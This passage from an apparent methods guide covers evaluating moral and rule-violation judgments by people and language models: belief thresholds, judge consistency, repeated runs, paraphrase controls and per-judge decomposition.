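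Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people worry more about a false accusation than about a factual mistake. Suppose someone is 60 percent sure that a dog counts as large. If wrongly accusing the owner is as bad as missing a violation, her threshold for saying yes should be 50 percent, so she says the dog is large. If a wrong accusation is twice as bad, her threshold rises to two-thirds, so she says it isn't. Her answer changes even though her belief about the dog stays the same, so a yes-or-no answer to a factual question can depend partly on values.

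The researchers conclude that judging violations is a holistic process that can't be neatly divided into finding facts and applying a rule. But if, as their own explanation suggests, people apply different thresholds to the same beliefs, asking for a probability instead of a yes or no could separate the two. The study didn't test this, and people might also give lower probabilities when they know what depends on their answers.

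In 2023, the researchers trained image and text classifiers, which are simpler than today's chatbots, on each set of answers. Classifiers trained on the factual answers were more likely to report a violation where people saw none. On average, they lost about as much accuracy as if 20 to 40 percent of their training labels had been corrupted. A developer who collects facts from one group and applies a rule mechanically could therefore build a system harsher than the people it is meant to imitate.

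### Controls for a sound evaluation

Any of these designs can mistake noise for a difference in construal or values, so every judge should see some cases more than once. Hammond's research shows why. For two judges who see the same facts, an equation he helped to develop gives the correlation between their verdicts:

agreement = G × R₁ × R₂ + C × √(1 − R₁²) × √(1 − R₂²)

G measures how closely the formulas that best describe the two judges match. R₁ and R₂ measure how well each formula predicts its judge's verdicts, and C is any agreement not captured by the formulas. If two judges have identical formulas (G = 1) but each follows theirs only moderately well, with R₁ = R₂ = 0.8 and C = 0, their verdicts correlate at 0.64. Dhami and Mumpower describe experiments in which pairs of people trained to judge differently gradually adopted similar formulas but kept disagreeing because they also became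 less consistent. Inconsistency accounted for more of the conflict than the differences between their formulas did.

Researchers should repeat runs of a model within a short period and record its exact version. Huang (2026) collected more than 1.35 million trials for *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* and documents a case where a model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. Command-line programs can also add text to the requests they send, which Huang examines, so researchers should save the full text that reached the model.

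Paraphrases show whether a verdict depends on wording that shouldn't matter. Researchers also need small edits that change the meaning, because a model that ignores the facts would easily pass a paraphrase test. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) gives an example. People approved of someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, with an average rating of 2.56. When "things for themselves" became "food for their children", people's average rating fell to −0.32, while the rating from GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, rose from 3.70 to 3.81.

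Researchers should ask a model about beliefs and verdicts in separate conversations, so that one answer can't influence the other. Wu and Shi went further and asked each motive question in its own request. Their results resemble those of Wu and Dreher, who asked all 28 questions at once, so the gap in perceived motives probably isn't caused by answering them together. Researchers should also average several reports of each belief. In studies of people, randomizing the question order can show whether one answer affected another.

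The model should be compared with individual judges, not with their average. Ruth differs from the model only in construal and Karl only in values, but their average, a person with p = 0.25 and m = 2.5, differs from it in both. This average person's score is −0.125, whereas Ruth's and Karl's scores average −0.35. The decomposition should therefore be done for each judge before any averaging. Two experts, as in Yu and colleagues' study, are too few to show how much people vary, and discarding the questions on which they disagree hides some of the variation. A model's repeated answers can't substitute for more people because, as Wu and Dreher point out, they are samples from one system, not additional respondents.

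Finally, researchers need to check that judges accept the facts in the text. Wu and Shi did this for Gemma by adding a sentence that stated the physician's motive. When the stated motive was to harm his colleague, the probe's reading and the model's rating of hostility both rose sharply. They also asked for motives in free text for a related story about an insurance employee. Gemma named a hostile motive in at most 1 percent of its answers, compared with 8.5 to 16.3 percent for people. Adding a sentence that gave the employee a grudge raised Gemma's figure to 55–93 percent, while an equally long sentence about moving an armchair left it at 0–7 percent. So Gemma can recognise hostility when the text includes a reason for it. Nobody showed people the versions with added sentences, so whether they would accept the stated motives is untested.

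Excluding participants who don't accept a stated fact can create a new bias. Those who condemn an act may be more likely to doubt that it was harmless, so excluding the doubters would make people look more tolerant than they are. It's better to ask all participants how likely they think each stated fact is, and to use their answers in the analysis instead of the figure in the text.
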